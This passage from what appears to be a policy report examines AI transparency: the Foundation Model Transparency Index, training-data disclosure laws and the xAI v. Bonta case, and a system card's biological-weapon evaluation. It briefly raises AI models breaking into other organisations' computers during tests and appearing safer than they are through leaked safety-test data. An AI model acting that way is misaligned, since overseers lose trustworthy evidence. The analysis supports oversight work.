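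Some companies did become more secretive. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its source of computing power in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, stopped giving the size of its training data. Meta published no technical report for its model Llama 4, and its score fell from 60 to 31. The French company Mistral's score fell from 55 to 18, and it received no points for the resources used to build its model. But IBM's score rose from 64 to 95, and the score of Writer, which sells AI to businesses, rose from 56 to 72.

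In 2025, companies scored lowest on disclosing the properties of their training data, such as its size, languages and subjects, earning 15% of the available points on average. They earned 25% for data on how people use the models, 26% for computing power, 29% for information on who uses the models and in which products, and 31% for how they acquired their data. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data. Ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the key information on environmental impact. Companies did much better on rules for users (69%) and on safeguards for the products and customers that use the model (75%).

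The companies whose models are thought to use the most computing power disclosed the least about it. IBM, the top scorer in the index, put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, very little by the largest developers' standards. The best-documented model was therefore among the least likely to concern people who oversee catastrophic risk.

### Regular transparency reports

The team behind the index has also proposed that companies publish such information regularly. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, bases its proposal on the reports in which social media companies disclose government requests and removals of content. It aims to avoid the weaknesses of those reports, which differ so much between companies that readers struggle to compare them. Its main recommendations are that each developer put everything in one place,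 that someone other than the developer decide what the report must cover, and that all developers use the same definitions and explain their methods.

Few companies have kept this up voluntarily. In 2024, 74% of the companies the team contacted agreed to write a report, but in 2025 only 30% did. Among those that declined, one said it was not an AI developer, another that this kind of transparency did not suit a company with business customers, and a third that its staff were too busy. Several laws now require some reports, as the section on frontier AI laws describes.

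Putting everything in one place would help even specialists. For the six companies that wrote no report in 2025, Wan and colleagues had an AI agent search alongside the human team. The agent found relevant information that the team had missed for 8 to 17 indicators per company, although it missed some of what the team found and people had to check its results. If experts miss that much after weeks of work, a legislator's assistant with an afternoon will find far less.

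### Similar scores, different disclosures

Midjourney, which makes an image generator, and Elon Musk's company xAI tied for last place in 2025 with 14 points each. They differed on 12 of the 100 indicators, each earning six points that the other did not. According to Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, xAI published test results for its model Grok 3 on subjects such as mathematics and science, and disclosed that it had trained the model on its own computers. Midjourney did neither. It received one point for safeguards that protect outside developers because it had no outside developers.

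OpenAI and DeepSeek are a clearer example. Their scores of 35 and 32 would look much the same in a ranking, but their results differed on 47 indicators. OpenAI earned 25 points that DeepSeek did not, DeepSeek earned 22 that OpenAI did not, and they had only 10 in common.

| Area (number of indicators) | OpenAI's o3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power (9) | 0 | 4 |
| Basic information about the model (4) | 0 | 3 |
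| Risks (5) | 3 | 1 |
| Safeguards in the model and against theft (5) | 4 | 1 |
| Monitoring after release (7) | 5 | 0 |
| Safeguards for products and customers (5) | 5 | 0 |

An engineer who wanted to build a similar model would learn more from DeepSeek's documentation, while OpenAI's would be more useful to an official who wanted to know what the developer had tested and what it had done about the results.

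DeepSeek also let anyone download its model's parameters, which earned it one point. With enough hardware, a government institute could run its own tests on such a model without asking the company or relying on its results. For verification, that may be more useful than several written disclosures. It also creates a serious risk, because the developer can't take the model back from everyone who has downloaded it if it turns out to be dangerous.

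### How many indicators concern catastrophic risk

By our count, 22 of the 100 indicators in the index's 2025 list would help an overseer of catastrophic risk. We counted an indicator if a full answer would provide evidence about the model's dangerous abilities, the safeguards and security that might prevent mass harm, or the ways people outside the development team would learn of a danger and act on it. We left out indicators that bear on these only indirectly.

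| Subject | What the indicators cover | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tests | Risks considered; test results; whether outsiders can repeat the tests; outside testers before release; contractors who assess risks | 5 |
| Safeguards and security | Safeguards added in training; the risk each one addresses; how well they work; whether outsiders can check this; protection against theft; defences against attacks on the developer's own products and on other companies' products | 7 |
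| Decisions | Risk thresholds; a body that reviews the model before release | 2 |
| Warnings | Rewards for finding flaws; a process for reporting them; legal protection for outside researchers; policies on security incidents and on misuse; whistleblower protection | 6 |
| Government | Joint evaluation after release; commitments to governments | 2 |

Someone else might count differently. Adding the two indicators on the total computing power used and the four on general capabilities would bring the count to 28. Counting only indicators that cover test results for the model and its safeguards, or the means of repeating those tests, would leave four.

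Even these indicators do not specifically require information about catastrophic risk. In 2025 IBM received all five points for risks. It reported test scores for an earlier Granite model on explicit content, deception, discrimination, harmful information, violence, substance abuse and leaks of personal data, but no separate score for biological weapons or cyberattacks. This omission is reasonable for a small model that IBM sells to businesses, but a frontier developer could earn the same point with the same list.

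The list has no indicator for the risks of a developer using a model internally before release. The scoring rules define a security incident as an outside threat to the model, and misuse as someone using the model to cause harm. A model that broke into another organisation's computers on its own during a test would fit neither definition. A company can also earn both incident points by publishing a policy, without disclosing any incident.

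The ranking is different on the ten relevant indicators, which cover risk tests, safeguards in the model and theft. Anthropic and OpenAI each earned 7 points on these, AI21 Labs 6, Writer 4, Google 3, and Alibaba and xAI none. In the full index, Writer scored 72 and AI21 Labs 66, while Anthropic scored 46 and OpenAI 35. A government that used the total score to decide which developers to worry about would probably choose the wrong ones.

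### Whether seeing a system helps anyone govern it

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford questioned the value of disclosure in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), first published online in 2016. They argued that seeing inside a system is different from understanding it, and that neither gives anyone the power to change it. Disclosure can shame a company only if the company cares about its reputation or somebody can punish it. Familiar objections to privacy notices also apply. Too much information hides what is important, and most individuals lack the time, training or influence to act on it. The system may also have changed by the time they read about it.

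Ananny and Crawford recommended examining the people, companies and institutions around a system, and who has the power to change what they do, as well as looking inside the system itself. Crawford also co-wrote the datasheets proposal, so she evidently did not object to documentation as such.

Wan and colleagues agree that transparency is "a nebulous concept" and treat this as a reason to measure it. With a list of 100 items, a company's staff know what to publish and outsiders know what to request. Outsiders can also test companies' excuses for not disclosing, because in nearly every large area of the index at least one company disclosed almost everything and another almost nothing. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that how much a company discloses depends mainly on how highly it chooses to prioritise transparency.

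The index has also led companies to disclose new information. An earlier study found that, of 16 companies that had promised the Biden administration to protect their models from theft, 11 had published nothing about how they did so by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies described their measures, some for the first time because the index team had asked.

But its influence on the largest developers looks limited. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the 2025 ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one. This fits Ananny and Crawford's argument, because a low score has no consequence beyond bad publicity.

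The dispute matters less when the reader has power over the developer. A regulator who can inspect the premises could check each measure in the developer's published description of how it protects a model from theft. Other readers can compare the description with those of competitors, but they have to trust that it is true.

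## Copyright holders: disclosure of training data

In the 2025 transparency index, companies scored lowest on describing the contents of their training data, which are the main issue for copyright holders. Illustrators, novelists, musicians and newspapers have been suing AI developers since early 2023, often without knowing which of their works a developer had copied.

### Why creators want a record of the works used

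A US court will expect a copyright owner who sues to name the works she says the company copied. A developer has no reason to buy a licence from an owner who can't show that the developer uses her work. In the EU, owners can opt out of commercial text and data mining, which includes AI training, but an owner who opts out can't tell whether a developer respected her choice or got a copy of her work from another website.

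A lawsuit by authors against Anthropic shows how valuable a list of works can be. The authors' lawyers learned through the case that Anthropic had downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries. In 2025 the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of about 480,000 works, and authors could look up their titles in a searchable list. The judge had ruled that training on books was fair use, which needs no permission, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. The payment therefore depended on how Anthropic had obtained the books, which nobody could have learned by questioning its chatbot.

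Even if disclosure shows that a developer used a work, the developer may owe the owner nothing. Shen and colleagues point out that disclosure would not protect creators if courts decide that training on copyrighted works is fair use. US judges have not settled this question. According to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*, 13 authors who lost to Meta on fair use asked the judge for permission to appeal, arguing that rulings on the question already differ.

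### Legal answers in Europe, the United States and Britain

| Rule or bill | Status | What the developer discloses | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU training-data summary | In force for new models since August 2025 | Kinds of data, large public datasets, the most heavily scraped websites | Everyone |
| California's AB 2013 | In force since January 2026, under challenge in court | A high-level summary covering 12 topics | Everyone |
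| TRAIN Act | Bill in Congress | Copies or records that identify an owner's works | An owner with a subpoena |
| CLEAR Act | Bill in Congress | A notice of the copyrighted works used | The US Copyright Office, for a public database |
| California's AB 412 | Held back in August 2026 | Which of an owner's registered works it used | An owner who asks |

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the official template as a six-page form in three parts. The first identifies the company, the model and the types of data. The second lists the sources, with separate headings for public datasets, private datasets, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data (data that another AI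 model or program generated). The third covers how the company respected opt-outs and removed illegal content. For scraped data, large companies must name the top 10% of domains by amount of content scraped. An illustrator might therefore find the large site where she posts her drawings, but probably not her own small website.

Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

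AB 2013 requires a similar public summary but has no template. Its 12 topics, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), include:

- the sources or owners of the datasets, and their purpose in the system;
- the types of data and how many data points there are, for which ranges are enough;
- whether the data include copyrighted, trademarked or patented material, and whether the developer bought or licensed them;
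- whether they include personal or aggregate consumer information;
- whether and why the developer cleaned or processed them;
- when it collected and first used them, and whether it used synthetic data.

The law covers systems released since 1 January 2022, including free ones, and applies to developers of any size. It exempts national security and defence systems available only to a federal agency, along with systems used solely for security or for flying aircraft.

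The bills in Congress would give creators more. Under the TRAIN Act, a copyright owner who swears to a good-faith belief that a developer used her work could get a subpoena from a court clerk, as copyright owners already can to identify suspected internet pirates. If the developer ignored the subpoena, a court would presume that the developer had copied the work. This is a stronger incentive to comply than a small fine, because it would weaken the developer's position in the lawsuit it hopes to avoid. The CLEAR Act would require developers, before releasing a model, to notify the Copyright Office about the works they used, whether or not an owner had asked.

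In Britain, the House of Lords voted repeatedly in 2025 to add a disclosure duty to a data bill. Beeban Kidron, a film director and member of the Lords, led the campaign. The government used its majority in the House of Commons to remove the duty each time, and promised a report instead. Ministers had originally wanted to let developers train on copyrighted works unless the owner opted out, with some transparency in return. In March 2026, after strong opposition from creators, they said they no longer had a preferred option.

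### How "a description" became "a high-level summary"

Jacqui Irwin, a member of the California Assembly, introduced AB 2013 in January 2024. Shen and colleagues trace how it changed over the next eight months. Early amendments expanded it to cover personal information, changes to the datasets and statistics about them. The Assembly's privacy committee considered the requirements modest and supported the bill as consumer protection, reasoning that Californians could not choose sensibly between AI products without knowing what data had gone into them.

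Other supporters had different goals. The California Labor Federation worried that employers would use AI to hire and assess workers, and wanted workers to know what data such systems were trained on. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, had similar concerns about jobs, housing and lending, according to its page *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*. Legislative staff said the bill might also help with problems of copyright, privacy, bias and false answers.

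Industry opponents argued that the bill was technically impractical, used vague terms and did too little to protect trade secrets. Legislators then replaced "a description" of the datasets with "a high-level summary" and narrowed the definition of artificial intelligence. When lobbyists complained that disclosure could harm competition and that the phrase "but not limited to" was too open-ended, the Senate added exemptions and allowed general ranges for the amount of data. Opponents then argued that only high-risk AI should have to meet its requirements. Legislators did not accept this, but they limited the bill to generative AI.

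That last change excluded many of the systems that had worried the labour federation, such as programs that rank job applicants without generating anything. The bill's supporters still had the same reasons for backing it, but the duty had become too general to serve most of those reasons.

### What the companies published

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all posted documents under AB 2013. OpenAI's is short and lists its sources as "publicly available data, data that we partner with third parties to access", information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It says OpenAI tries to reduce the amount of personal information and that users can opt out of having their data used. According to Popular AI, the document also says data collection began around 2018.

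Google's statement is similarly brief, although it covers everything from advertising tools and YouTube to the Gemini chatbot. Google acknowledges that its datasets "may include or reference material that is subject to copyright" and that some include personal information. Anthropic's statement is the most detailed of the three. The company tries to address every topic in the law and gives some information on how it acquires and processes data. Shen and colleagues conclude that none of the three statements is specific enough to protect anyone's copyright or personal data.

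An illustrator who read these disclosures would learn that the data may well include copyrighted pictures, which she probably assumed already. A named source and a collection period would be most useful to her, because she could check whether her drawing was online there at the time.

The EU's template is more specific, but when Blankvoort and colleagues searched for training data summaries in January 2026, they found only five. None came from a major developer, although several had released updated models since the template appeared. The researchers then reviewed earlier work on technical documentation and chose six criteria for judging a summary's quality. Four measure how transparent it is (clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness), and two measure whether people can use it (accessibility and comprehension). They turned these into 242 checks, of which 54 concern general information,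 46 scraped data and only 14 user data. Each part of the template gets its own result, so a privacy group can look only at the one for user data.

The method can reveal an empty field or an evasive answer. It is much harder to judge whether a summary is correct, because a reader who has only the summary cannot tell whether the company left out a dataset. Five summaries from smaller developers are also weak evidence of what a frontier developer will publish.

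### The objection to work-by-work lists

Many creators want developers to list the individual works instead. EFF objected to AB 412 on the grounds that developers can't reliably tell who owns the material, and the same objection applies to any such list. Copyright begins when someone creates a work, so almost every blog post and holiday photograph has an owner. The Copyright Office's catalogue covers only registered works and mainly records titles and names, so a developer can't use it to look up an unlabelled drawing.

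This is a strong argument against the CLEAR Act's approach, which would require developers to identify the works without help from owners. It is weaker against membership access, because the owner can supply the drawing and proof that it is hers, and the developer only has to search for a match.

Such searches are feasible for text. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit developer that publishes its training data, released a tool that searches trillions of words of that data in seconds for passages that match a model's answer. Images are harder to search for, since someone may have cropped, resized or recoloured a drawing before it reached the dataset. EFF's point about cost also still holds, since a start-up would struggle to run a search service and handle disputes about near matches.

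### Five levels of disclosure and two questions

Shen and colleagues sort training-data disclosures into five levels, from general facts about a dataset to the dataset itself. The table shows what each level would reveal to an illustrator who wants to know whether a developer used one of her drawings, and to a biosecurity official who wants to know whether the developer removed papers that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen.

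| Level | What the developer provides | What the illustrator learns | What the official learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset facts | Types and amounts of data, cleaning steps | The data include copyrighted images | The developer claims to have filtered out hazardous biology |
| Supply chain | Where, when and under what licence it got the data; who labelled them | It scraped a site where she had posted the drawing | It scraped or licensed a certain archive of journals |
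| Membership access | A yes or no about a given item | Whether the drawing is there | Whether each paper on a list of known hazards is there |
| Samples | Part of the data | Almost certainly nothing | What typical documents look like after filtering |
| Full access | All the data | Whether the drawing or an edited copy is there | How much hazardous material remains |

AB 2013 and the EU template require disclosure only about the supply chain, and only about parts of it. For example, neither requires a developer to disclose what it paid the people who labelled its data.

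The illustrator needs membership access, meaning a way to check whether particular works are in the dataset. This only partly helps the official, because a dangerous method may also appear in a textbook, a translation or a forum post that is not on the official's list. Samples would not reliably show whether the dataset contains hazardous material either. If one document in ten million were hazardous, a random sample of a million documents would have about a 90% chance of containing none, yet a dataset of ten billion would contain a thousand.

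The official therefore needs to search everything, but doesn't have to take a copy. Staff from a government institute could run their own search program on the developer's computers and take away only the results, which would have to stay confidential.

Their questions also differ in how easy the answers are to verify. Researchers have methods for testing whether a model learned from data that a developer has disclosed. It is much harder to show that the developer disclosed everything, which is what the official needs to know. Shen and colleagues discuss having a developer publish a digital fingerprint of its dataset before training and prove afterwards that it used nothing else. Existing methods for such proofs are too inefficient for large models. Even if they worked, a trivial change to a document would alter its fingerprint, so the proof could not rule out lightly edited copies.

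Creators can also hide a "canary", a unique string of text, in a work. A model that reproduces the string was almost certainly trained on the work. Image owners can try hiding faint patterns in their images for the same purpose. These marks help only with works published from now on, and only if the developer's data cleaning doesn't remove them.

### What plaintiffs see in court

Some copyright owners have obtained full access by suing, though few illustrators could afford the lawyers and experts needed to search the data. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a case brought by authors, a court order allowed the authors' representatives to inspect OpenAI's training data in a secure room, on a computer without internet access. The New York Times obtained similar access in its own case. In November 2024 its lawyers reported that OpenAI's engineers had accidentally erased some of the results after the lawyers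 and their experts had spent more than 150 hours searching.

Inspectors with access to the training data may also fail to find a copied work. Shen and colleagues warn that a search for exact phrases will miss paraphrases, translations and copies with typing errors. If a law defined "use" as an exact match, a developer could avoid the law by altering the text slightly.

When a developer writes its own list of training material, the plaintiffs have to trust it or persuade the judge not to. In a case over magazines, Meta disclosed only nine issues from a 17-year period as training material. The judge told Meta's lawyer that this seemed "rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. A judge who doubts a list can order the company to search again or let the plaintiffs look for themselves, a remedy that readers of a summary under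 AB 2013 don't have.

Courts keep most of this material confidential. The lawyers who inspect it may use it only for the case, so a biosecurity official would not see it, even if it showed that a developer had trained on hazardous papers.

### Three gaps, and the lesson of food labels

Supporters of disclosure often compare it to nutrition labels on food. Shen and colleagues examine the comparison and find the record of food labels discouraging. They identify three gaps between the goals of training-data laws and their effects.

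The specification gap is the difference between what a law is supposed to achieve and what it makes companies disclose. For example, a copyright owner needs to check whether a particular work is in the training data, but AB 2013 provides only a summary. The EU's rule that data for high-risk AI should be representative of the people it affects has a similar gap, because an auditor could check this only with a large random sample or the whole dataset. Representativeness might also be the wrong thing to check, since a developer can correct for unbalanced data during training, and balanced data do not guarantee a fair system.

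The enforcement gap is the difference between what the law requires of companies and what anyone makes them do. In 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested random products and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agencies responsible later gave up random testing. From 1998 to 2008, the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Competitors sometimes enforce the rules instead. The juice company POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola over a drink marketed as pomegranate juice, while the authorities were investigating POM's own health claims.

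Enforcing AB 2013 will be harder because outsiders cannot measure a training set the way a laboratory can measure vitamins. The law names no agency to enforce it. Enforcement will likely rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and the state's Justice Department has requested money for this work. Private parties can sue only if the failure to disclose cost them money, and they cannot collect the penalties. By contrast, a US copyright owner can win up to $150,000 for each registered work that someone deliberately infringed. A developer that fears copyright claims may therefore find it cheaper to disclose too little under AB 2013 than to give plaintiffs evidence.

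The impact gap remains even if companies disclose the right facts accurately. Americans who take out a home loan may face dozens of disclosure forms, which have not stopped predatory lending. Companies also adapt to disclosure rules in unhelpful ways. After a US law made sesame a labelled allergen, more foods listed it as an ingredient, because declaring it was less risky for companies than omitting it. Google's statement that its data "may include" copyrighted material similarly protects the company, but it applies to nearly every large model, so it doesn't help anyone choose between them.

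Food labels have had successes too. A 2019 review of 60 studies by Siyi Shangguan and colleagues found that labelling was associated with a drop of about 64% in the artificial trans fat in products. Manufacturers changed their recipes, which benefited even people who never read labels. But manufacturers had substitutes for trans fat, and regulators could test for it. AI developers say they have no good substitute for training on most of the internet.

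### *xAI v. Bonta*

Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. The company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It argued that the law is unconstitutional because it violates the First Amendment by forcing the company to speak, takes the company's property by destroying the value of its trade secrets, and is too vague for a developer to know what to disclose.

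Despite the lawsuit, xAI published a training-data summary in its safety framework, where it explains how it manages catastrophic risk. Like the others, this summary names only broad groups of sources.

In early March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He found that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

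The appeal depends largely on how strictly the court will review the law. xAI wants strict scrutiny, which would require California to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is closely tailored to it. Few laws survive that test. Judge Bernal applied intermediate scrutiny, which is less demanding. California and its supporters prefer the still more lenient test in *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision on advertising by lawyers. Under *Zauderer*, a state can require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its products if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial public interest and not unduly burdensome.

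Both sides can cite earlier Ninth Circuit rulings. In 2024 the court sided with X, another of Musk's companies, against a California law that made social media platforms report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. In 2025 it upheld an Oregon law that requires drug companies to report pricing information. A list of data sources looks more like the pricing report. But xAI also objects that California wants the summaries partly to expose bias, and argues that its choice of data is an editorial judgement. The state's supporters reply that bias in this sense is a technical flaw, like the error in a traffic model trained only on weekday data.

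California's position also has a weakness. Its lawyers argue that the law is not burdensome because the summaries are general and xAI has not identified a specific secret that it would have to reveal. They also argue that the law is useful because the same summaries help people compare products, but the more general a summary is, the less it helps customers compare them. xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources would reveal to competitors what data to collect, but it has not yet shown this with its own published summary.

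At the hearing on 18 November 2026, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, Popular AI reported. The court had published no decision by 28 November. It is deciding only whether to suspend the law for now, and developers must comply in the meantime.

A broad First Amendment ruling for the company could also endanger the disclosure rules in the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Even intermediate scrutiny would make those laws easier for companies to challenge and delay. A ruling based on trade secrets or vagueness would threaten the laws less.

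### Whether the law's supporters make a safety case

This wider risk helps explain why AI safety groups joined a case about training data. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a non-profit, filed a friend-of-court brief in July with 28 other organisations and scholars, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the National Association of Voice Actors and several child-safety groups. Encode and the Secure AI Project, which campaign on risks from advanced AI, also joined the brief, as did the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

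The brief compares AB 2013 to an ingredient label and defends it mainly as consumer protection. It argues that financial advisers need to know whether a tool was trained on confidential market information, and that a hospital may be liable if an AI system it buys breaks privacy rules. It also raises public health, child safety and privacy, and suggests that disclosure could show whether a developer trained a chatbot on material linked to delusions or suicide, or on datasets known to contain images of child abuse.

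These safety arguments all concern risks to consumers, and the brief doesn't cite preventing mass harm as a public interest. That choice makes sense in court, since the legislature passed AB 2013 to help consumers and the *Zauderer* test suits ordinary product information. But a win on these grounds would not settle whether a state can make a company disclose its assessment of catastrophic risk.

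The child-abuse example does show what better access can achieve. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than a thousand confirmed abuse images through LAION-5B, a public list of links to billions of pictures that developers had used to train image generators. He could do this because the list was open to anyone. A summary describing it as "publicly available images" would have been accurate but would not have revealed the abuse images.

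The Center for AI and Digital Policy makes the most direct argument about catastrophic risk. It states that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and that without data transparency nobody can tell whether a developer has removed it. In a brief filed jointly with AI researchers, it also warns that undisclosed data can hide "benchmark contamination", meaning test questions in the training data, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026).

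### What training data can tell a safety overseer

There is good evidence that filtering works, at least for small models. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats. The models performed much worse on that subject and about as well on others. They also resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. This matters most for models that anyone can download, because users can remove other safeguards. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, so filtering may fail for a model that can search the web.

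An official would learn little about such a filter from disclosures under AB 2013. The law requires developers to disclose whether and why they cleaned their data, and a sentence about removing harmful content would probably satisfy it. The official would need the definition of hazardous material, the filter's error rate and a way to check both. Even then, a test of what the finished model can do would be more direct evidence of danger. With access to the data, the official could also explain the test result and get some idea of whether the safeguard would last.

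Leaked test questions are a more immediate problem. They can make a model appear more capable than it is, and outsiders could not rule them out for GPT-4. If the training data include descriptions of a safety test and how a well-behaved model should respond, the model may also appear safer than it is. In 2024, Andy Zhang and colleagues examined 30 developers and found that only nine either reported how much their training and test data overlapped or published enough data for others to check.

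Neither AB 2013 nor the EU template requires a developer to report how much its training data overlaps with test questions. This would be one of the easier disclosures to add, since the developer could search the data for each question and publish the number of matches without revealing any other data. Some test designers also include a canary, a unique string of text, in their files so that developers can find the files and remove them from training data. Outsiders can then check whether a model can reproduce the string, which would suggest that it was trained on the files.

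The amount of data can also help an overseer estimate the scale of training, which governments use to decide which models need the most scrutiny. For a language model, the number of calculations in the main training run is roughly six times the parameters multiplied by the tokens. Meta disclosed that it trained its 2024 model Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. This gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations, nearly four times the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

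The public summaries are too coarse for estimating how much computing power went into a model. For text, the EU template has one box for anything between 1 billion and 10 trillion tokens, so the estimate could vary by a factor of 10,000. Many developers also keep the number of parameters secret. And the formula leaves out earlier, abandoned training runs and much of the later training in which models practise tasks and learn from the results. An overseer who wants the computing power figure would do better to ask for it directly.

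## Safety researchers: evaluation reports and safety frameworks

Knowing what a model was trained on gives an overseer only a rough idea of what it can do. Safety researchers want developers to find out by testing, and to report the results. These researchers work at universities, at non-profits such as METR, in government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and at the AI companies themselves. They want to know:

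- what a model can do at its most dangerous, for example when an expert with bad intentions uses it without safeguards;
- how it behaves when it has a chance to cause harm, such as whether it stays within the limits of its task;
- what safeguards the developer has added and how often they fail;
- how the developer uses the model inside the company, including before release.

Developers answer these questions in two kinds of document. System cards report the results of dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause severe harm. Safety frameworks state in advance which abilities would be too dangerous without extra protection and what the developer would do about them.

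### From voluntary promises to safety frameworks

In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to have employees and outsiders try to make each major new model misbehave before its release, and to publish a report on the model, including any dangerous capabilities they could responsibly disclose. Nine more companies joined over the following year. No official was responsible for checking whether the companies kept their commitments.

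President Biden turned part of this into a legal duty that October with Executive Order 14110. A company that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, or planned to, had to report to the federal government, but not to the public, on the training, its protections against theft of the model and the model's results in safety tests. The threshold was between two and three times the computation used to train Llama 3.1. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, it was a thousand times lower. Because the duty began before training was complete, the government could learn about a model while only its developer had access to it. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed collecting the reports every quarter, but it had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

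Sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by February 2025 that set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. They also agreed to be open about how they applied the framework, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. By March 2025, 12 of the 20 had published a framework.

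A threshold in a safety framework shows officials how serious the developer considers a test result and what it promised to do in that case. An official who saw only the test score would have to guess how worried to be. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that its model GPT-6 Astra met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. Astra had scored 100% on a test of exploiting software flaws and found two previously unknown vulnerabilities, according to The Next Web (2026), and its abilities had led OpenAI to slow the release and restrict access.

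But the company writes the framework, decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, and can change the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Such updates may be justified, since early thresholds were often vague. Still, anyone comparing a company's conclusions over time has to check whether the model or the threshold changed.

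### One result, line by line

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, runs to more than 200 pages. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable. Mythos has looser restrictions in areas such as biology, and Anthropic gives only vetted people and organisations direct access to it. One of the biological tests in the card is about designing RNA sequences.

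The test addresses the threat of a new biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic's framework has two capability levels for biological and chemical weapons. At CB-1, a model could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known weapon. At CB-2, it could replace the world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new one. Anthropic already treats its recent models as having CB-1 capabilities and protects them accordingly, so it mainly had to decide whether CB-2 applied.

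The model receives a set of RNA sequences with a score for each, but no information about the experiment that produced the scores. It has to predict the scores of other sequences and then design new ones that score as high as possible. The task is harmless, but designing biological sequences is an early step in many ways of making a weapon. Anthropic calls the test a "necessary but insufficient" indicator of that ability. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics supplied the sequences and has not published them, so the answers are very unlikely to have been in the model's training data.

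The human baseline comes from 57 people who have taken Dyno's test since 2018. Anthropic describes them as being from the leading edge of the US job market for machine learning in biology. They were told to spend no more than two to three hours on the test. This is an unusually strong comparison group, although people who took the test in 2018 would have had much weaker software than those who took it recently.

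Elicitation is the effort testers make to draw out a model's full ability. In the basic version of the test, Anthropic gave the model minimal prompting, a graphics processor, standard scientific software, two hours of computing time, one million tokens and eight attempts. In another version, the model had 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded reports by an earlier Claude model, with instructions to improve on them. It did better on every measure in this second version, which suggests that the basic version did not show its full ability. Anthropic changed the time, the tokens and the examples together, so a reader can't tell which helped.

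Anthropic set two benchmarks for a notable result, which required the model's average to beat either 75% or all of the human participants. Mythos 5.1 met the 75% benchmark on both prediction and design. On prediction it also exceeded the 90th percentile, and one of its attempts beat the best human score. Anthropic concluded that the model "matches the top US labor-market performers" on this kind of task. This is slightly generous, since the card does not report that the model's average beat the best human on either measure.

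Anthropic decided that the model did not count as CB-2 even though it did very well on a test for CB-2, mainly because of what happened when experts used it to plan an attack. They rated its help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, a third gave it 0, and the biologists' median rating was 2. No expert gave it a 4. Reviewers reported that the model produced few new ideas, presented overoptimistic plans, guessed at important figures and sometimes misrepresented published findings.

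Other evidence in the card is less reassuring. In an exercise on protecting crops from an engineered disease, small teams of biologists and AI specialists worked with the model. Graders could not reliably tell general biologists' plans from those of plant disease specialists, and seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

Anthropic's conclusion is plausible, because designing sequences for two hours is far from developing, producing and testing a weapon. The company also kept the stricter biological safeguards it had introduced with Mythos 5. But the judgement is a difficult one, and in June Anthropic called the same decision about Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks after the one for Mythos 5.1, reaches the same conclusion, on the grounds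 that several of the weaknesses remain.

### What an overseer could not check

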